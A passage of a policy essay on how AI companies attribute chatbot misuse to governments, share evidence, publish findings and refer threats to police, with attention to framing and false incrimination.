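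The queue should include cases with no framing, because a team could catch every forgery by suspecting everything. Suppose one real case in 500 involves framing. A team that catches 90 percent of framing attempts, but also suspects framing in 5 percent of other cases, would raise about 26 alarms in 500 cases and be right about one of them. An alarm is therefore enough to justify a second look, but not enough to clear B. The testers would also have to keep a list of the invented cases, so that none reached another company or the police.

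### Two providers, one disguise

Suppose a second provider finds someone on its own chatbot preparing emails to the same port, in the same language, during the same office hours, and claiming to work for the same ministry. Both companies conclude that B is responsible. Their agreement makes it less likely that either team misread its logs, but it barely changes the chance that someone deceived them both, because a state posing as B would have used the same disguise on both platforms.

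A second company adds much more when it has a different kind of data. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes accounts whose activity overlapped with groups that two security companies, Proofpoint and Volexity, had already reported. Someone had registered at least one of the accounts with an email address that had reportedly sent phishing messages. OpenAI could see what the users asked ChatGPT to do, and the security companies had studied the attacks. The shared address links the account to the attacks better than a similar style would, unless somebody had taken over the mailbox. But the address doesn't identify a government. For that, OpenAI relied on signs that the activity fitted the needs of Chinese intelligence, and an imitator could have studied those needs too.

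Anthropic describes a network of fake dating apps that similarly divided its work among AI models. The operators used Claude for the conversations, another company's model to suggest replies to paid workers, and an image model for profile pictures. Anthropic shared the relevant details with the other providers, which could then examine parts of the operation that Anthropic couldn't see.

Besides Microsoft's promise to notify other providers, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement in March 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Neither arrangement requires companies to track which findings rest on the same evidence.

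The law also limits what companies can share. American law restricts when companies that carry or store people's communications may disclose the contents, with exceptions for emergencies and for protecting the service. How far this applies to chatbots is unsettled. A 2015 statute protects companies that share technical signs of hacking, but they must remove unrelated personal information. Congress let that statute lapse for several weeks in late 2025 before temporarily renewing it. European data protection law also requires companies to have a legal basis for passing on personal data.

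These limits encourage companies to share addresses and conclusions rather than conversations, which gives the recipient little to check. A provider could improve on this by sending the traces first and revealing its conclusion only after the other company has reached its own. That would take too long during an attack, but a delay of a few days matters less when deciding whom to name in a report.

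### What to publish, and when

Publishing indicators lets outsiders check part of a finding, but a careless list can incriminate people who only share a server or VPN with the attackers. In the dating app case, Anthropic published only infrastructure that it believed the operators controlled. It gave the app publishers' identities privately to Apple and Google, which could act on them without exposing anyone by mistake. The same approach would suit the port case.

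The report should also name the main alternative explanation and say why the provider rejected it. For the port account, the reason would be that the user had summarised the ministry's budget six weeks before it was published. Readers could then see how much the conclusion depends on that one document, and someone who knew of an earlier leak could come forward.

Each published clue also shows deceivers what to forge. This matters less for evidence that is hard to fake, such as the unpublished budget, so providers can be most open about that evidence and should say less about mistakes that deceivers could easily correct. They could show the evidence they withhold to a few outside experts in confidence, much as Twitter once gave researchers data on the networks it removed.

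If the report turns out to be wrong, the provider should correct the web page and send the correction to its own detection team and to every partner and official who received the original finding. After the Central African case, Anthropic built automated detection for similar behaviour. If a provider did the same after mistaking a framer for B, its software might connect later accounts to the wrong country. The provider should also keep the old version available, with the changes marked.

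An accused party needs a way to answer. Anthropic's existing appeal form is for banned users, who log in with the banned account to fill it in. B's transport ministry couldn't do that if a stranger had opened the account in its name. A provider could set up a separate channel for anyone named in a report and, like many newspapers, ask for comment before publishing. The ministry might show that the budget had already circulated outside the government. It might also lie, stall or threaten to sue, so the provider should secure its evidence before asking and set a short deadline.

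None of this has to prolong the harm, because stopping the attack doesn't require knowing who ordered it. On the first day, the provider can ban the account, warn the port and send it the addresses to block, though it has to wait before naming a country. One exception is when knowing the likely sponsor would help predict who will be attacked next. The provider could then warn those targets privately and tell them how uncertain the attribution is.

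### Warning the police

When someone's life is under threat, an AI company can't wait for a careful attribution. The rules for such cases came under scrutiny after an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026.

OpenAI had banned one of the attacker's accounts in June 2025. In a letter to the Canadian government, the company's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote that software had flagged the account and staff had reviewed it, but they didn't tell the police because they had found no "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI has since loosened its criteria, and may now refer a user who hasn't discussed a target, method or time if there may still be a risk of imminent violence. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account today.

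O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria "several months ago", which would be before the shooting, and Global News asked the company for the exact timing. After the shooting, OpenAI promised to strengthen the criteria further and set up direct contact with Canadian police. It admitted that its system for recognising banned users had missed a second account, which it found only after the attacker's name became public. An investigator deciding who was behind the port emails would face the same difficulty in linking accounts.

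The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* reports that the Canadian government asked OpenAI to review a year of flagged messages, and asked experts at the Canadian AI Safety Institute to assess the company's new protocols. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, argued for enforceable duties. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) notes that Canadian and American law currently allow companies to give the government personal information in an emergency but don't require it.

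The dispute has since moved to the courts. In September, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reported that British Columbia had sued OpenAI in California. The province's attorney general also asked for a change to Canada's Criminal Code, according to *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (The Canadian Press, 2026). A month later, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reported that the company was contesting an order to give documents to the province's privacy commissioner.

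By contrast, Sharon Polsky of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada questioned, in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state". OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company gave no baseline, so outsiders can't tell how much the number has grown. It plans to publish regular reports from early 2027.

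A lower threshold should catch more real dangers, but it also makes it more tempting to frame someone. Under the old standard, someone impersonating an enemy would have needed to fake a credible and imminent plan. Less specific talk may now be enough. As a hypothetical example, if the chance that a fake leads to a referral rises from 5 to 30 percent, a deceiver needs about three attempts on average instead of 20. This could resemble swatting, in which someone reports a fake emergency to send armed police to a victim's home.

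A dissident is a more likely victim than a state, because these criteria concern violence by individuals. But someone could also pose as an official from B who was planning an attack. The police might then hear about a plot by B within hours, before the provider's attribution team had started investigating.

After Tumbler Ridge, providers would do better to state their doubts in a warning than to return to the old threshold. A provider could tell the police what the user wrote, whether anyone has verified who holds the account, and whether someone else may have had access. The police could then respond to the danger immediately while treating the person's identity as unconfirmed. The provider should leave out any suspected government sponsor unless naming it would help the police prevent the attack. OpenAI could also publish how many of its referrals turned out to concern the wrong person,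 which would help show whether false incrimination is a real problem or mostly theoretical.

### Rules from other fields

Article 23 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to stop processing complaints from anyone who frequently submits obviously unfounded ones. The platform must warn the person first, and the suspension lasts for a reasonable period. Before imposing it, the platform must consider the number of unfounded complaints, their share of the person's total, the seriousness of the abuse and, where possible, the person's intent.

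This rule helps against mass reporting of dissidents if the platform can tell which complainants are working together. It would do little to stop a framer, who might need only one tip and would make sure it wasn't obviously unfounded. The rule was also written for platforms that show users' material to the public, so it doesn't clearly cover tips about private chats with an AI model. A provider could still record how accurate each tipster has been, and it would need that record anyway to choose a letter in the Admiralty code.

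American intelligence agencies have rules for how analysts write reports. Congress called for them in a 2004 law, after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken claims about Iraqi weapons. Under the 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203, analysts must describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate information from assumptions and analyse alternatives. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* describes the official who has to ensure that reports comply, and examines whether the directive is adequate.

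Anthropic's GTG-1002 report would not have met the standard on sources, since it didn't explain what evidence pointed to China. Providers could adopt these standards at little expense. But an analyst can describe the sources well, express suitable doubt and still name the wrong country, because following the standards doesn't reveal whether a document is fake. The standards are also less useful to the public than to officials who can ask to see the secret evidence. American agencies leave much of that evidence out of their own public accusations.

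An independent attribution body would go further by taking the final judgement away from the company. In 2017 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed an international organisation, inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would investigate cyberattacks by states and publish the evidence. In a Microsoft-sponsored study the same year, RAND researchers designed a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium that would exclude governments. For AI misuse, such a body would address the complaint that OpenAI has a commercial stake in cases such as the campaign against data centres.

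Such a body would also face serious obstacles. The evidence consists mostly of private conversations, and a company could hand over only those that supported its finding. Without access to intelligence agencies' sources, the body could have shown that someone forged the North Korean clue in Olympic Destroyer, but probably not that Russian officers were responsible. A deceiver would have one set of methods to study instead of several. Reporting would also be slower.

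Guilty states could reject its findings. In 2018, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons gained the power to identify those behind chemical attacks in Syria, and Russia dismissed its conclusions about the Syrian air force. Its investigators still gave other governments a detailed account to judge, which is more than a company provides when it publishes only a country's name.

A smaller version would be easier to start. Several providers could appoint a panel of experts from different countries and show it the files whenever they planned to accuse a government. The panel could check whether the evidence justified the stated confidence and how much of that evidence the suspected deceiver could have produced alone, and it wouldn't have to decide who was guilty.
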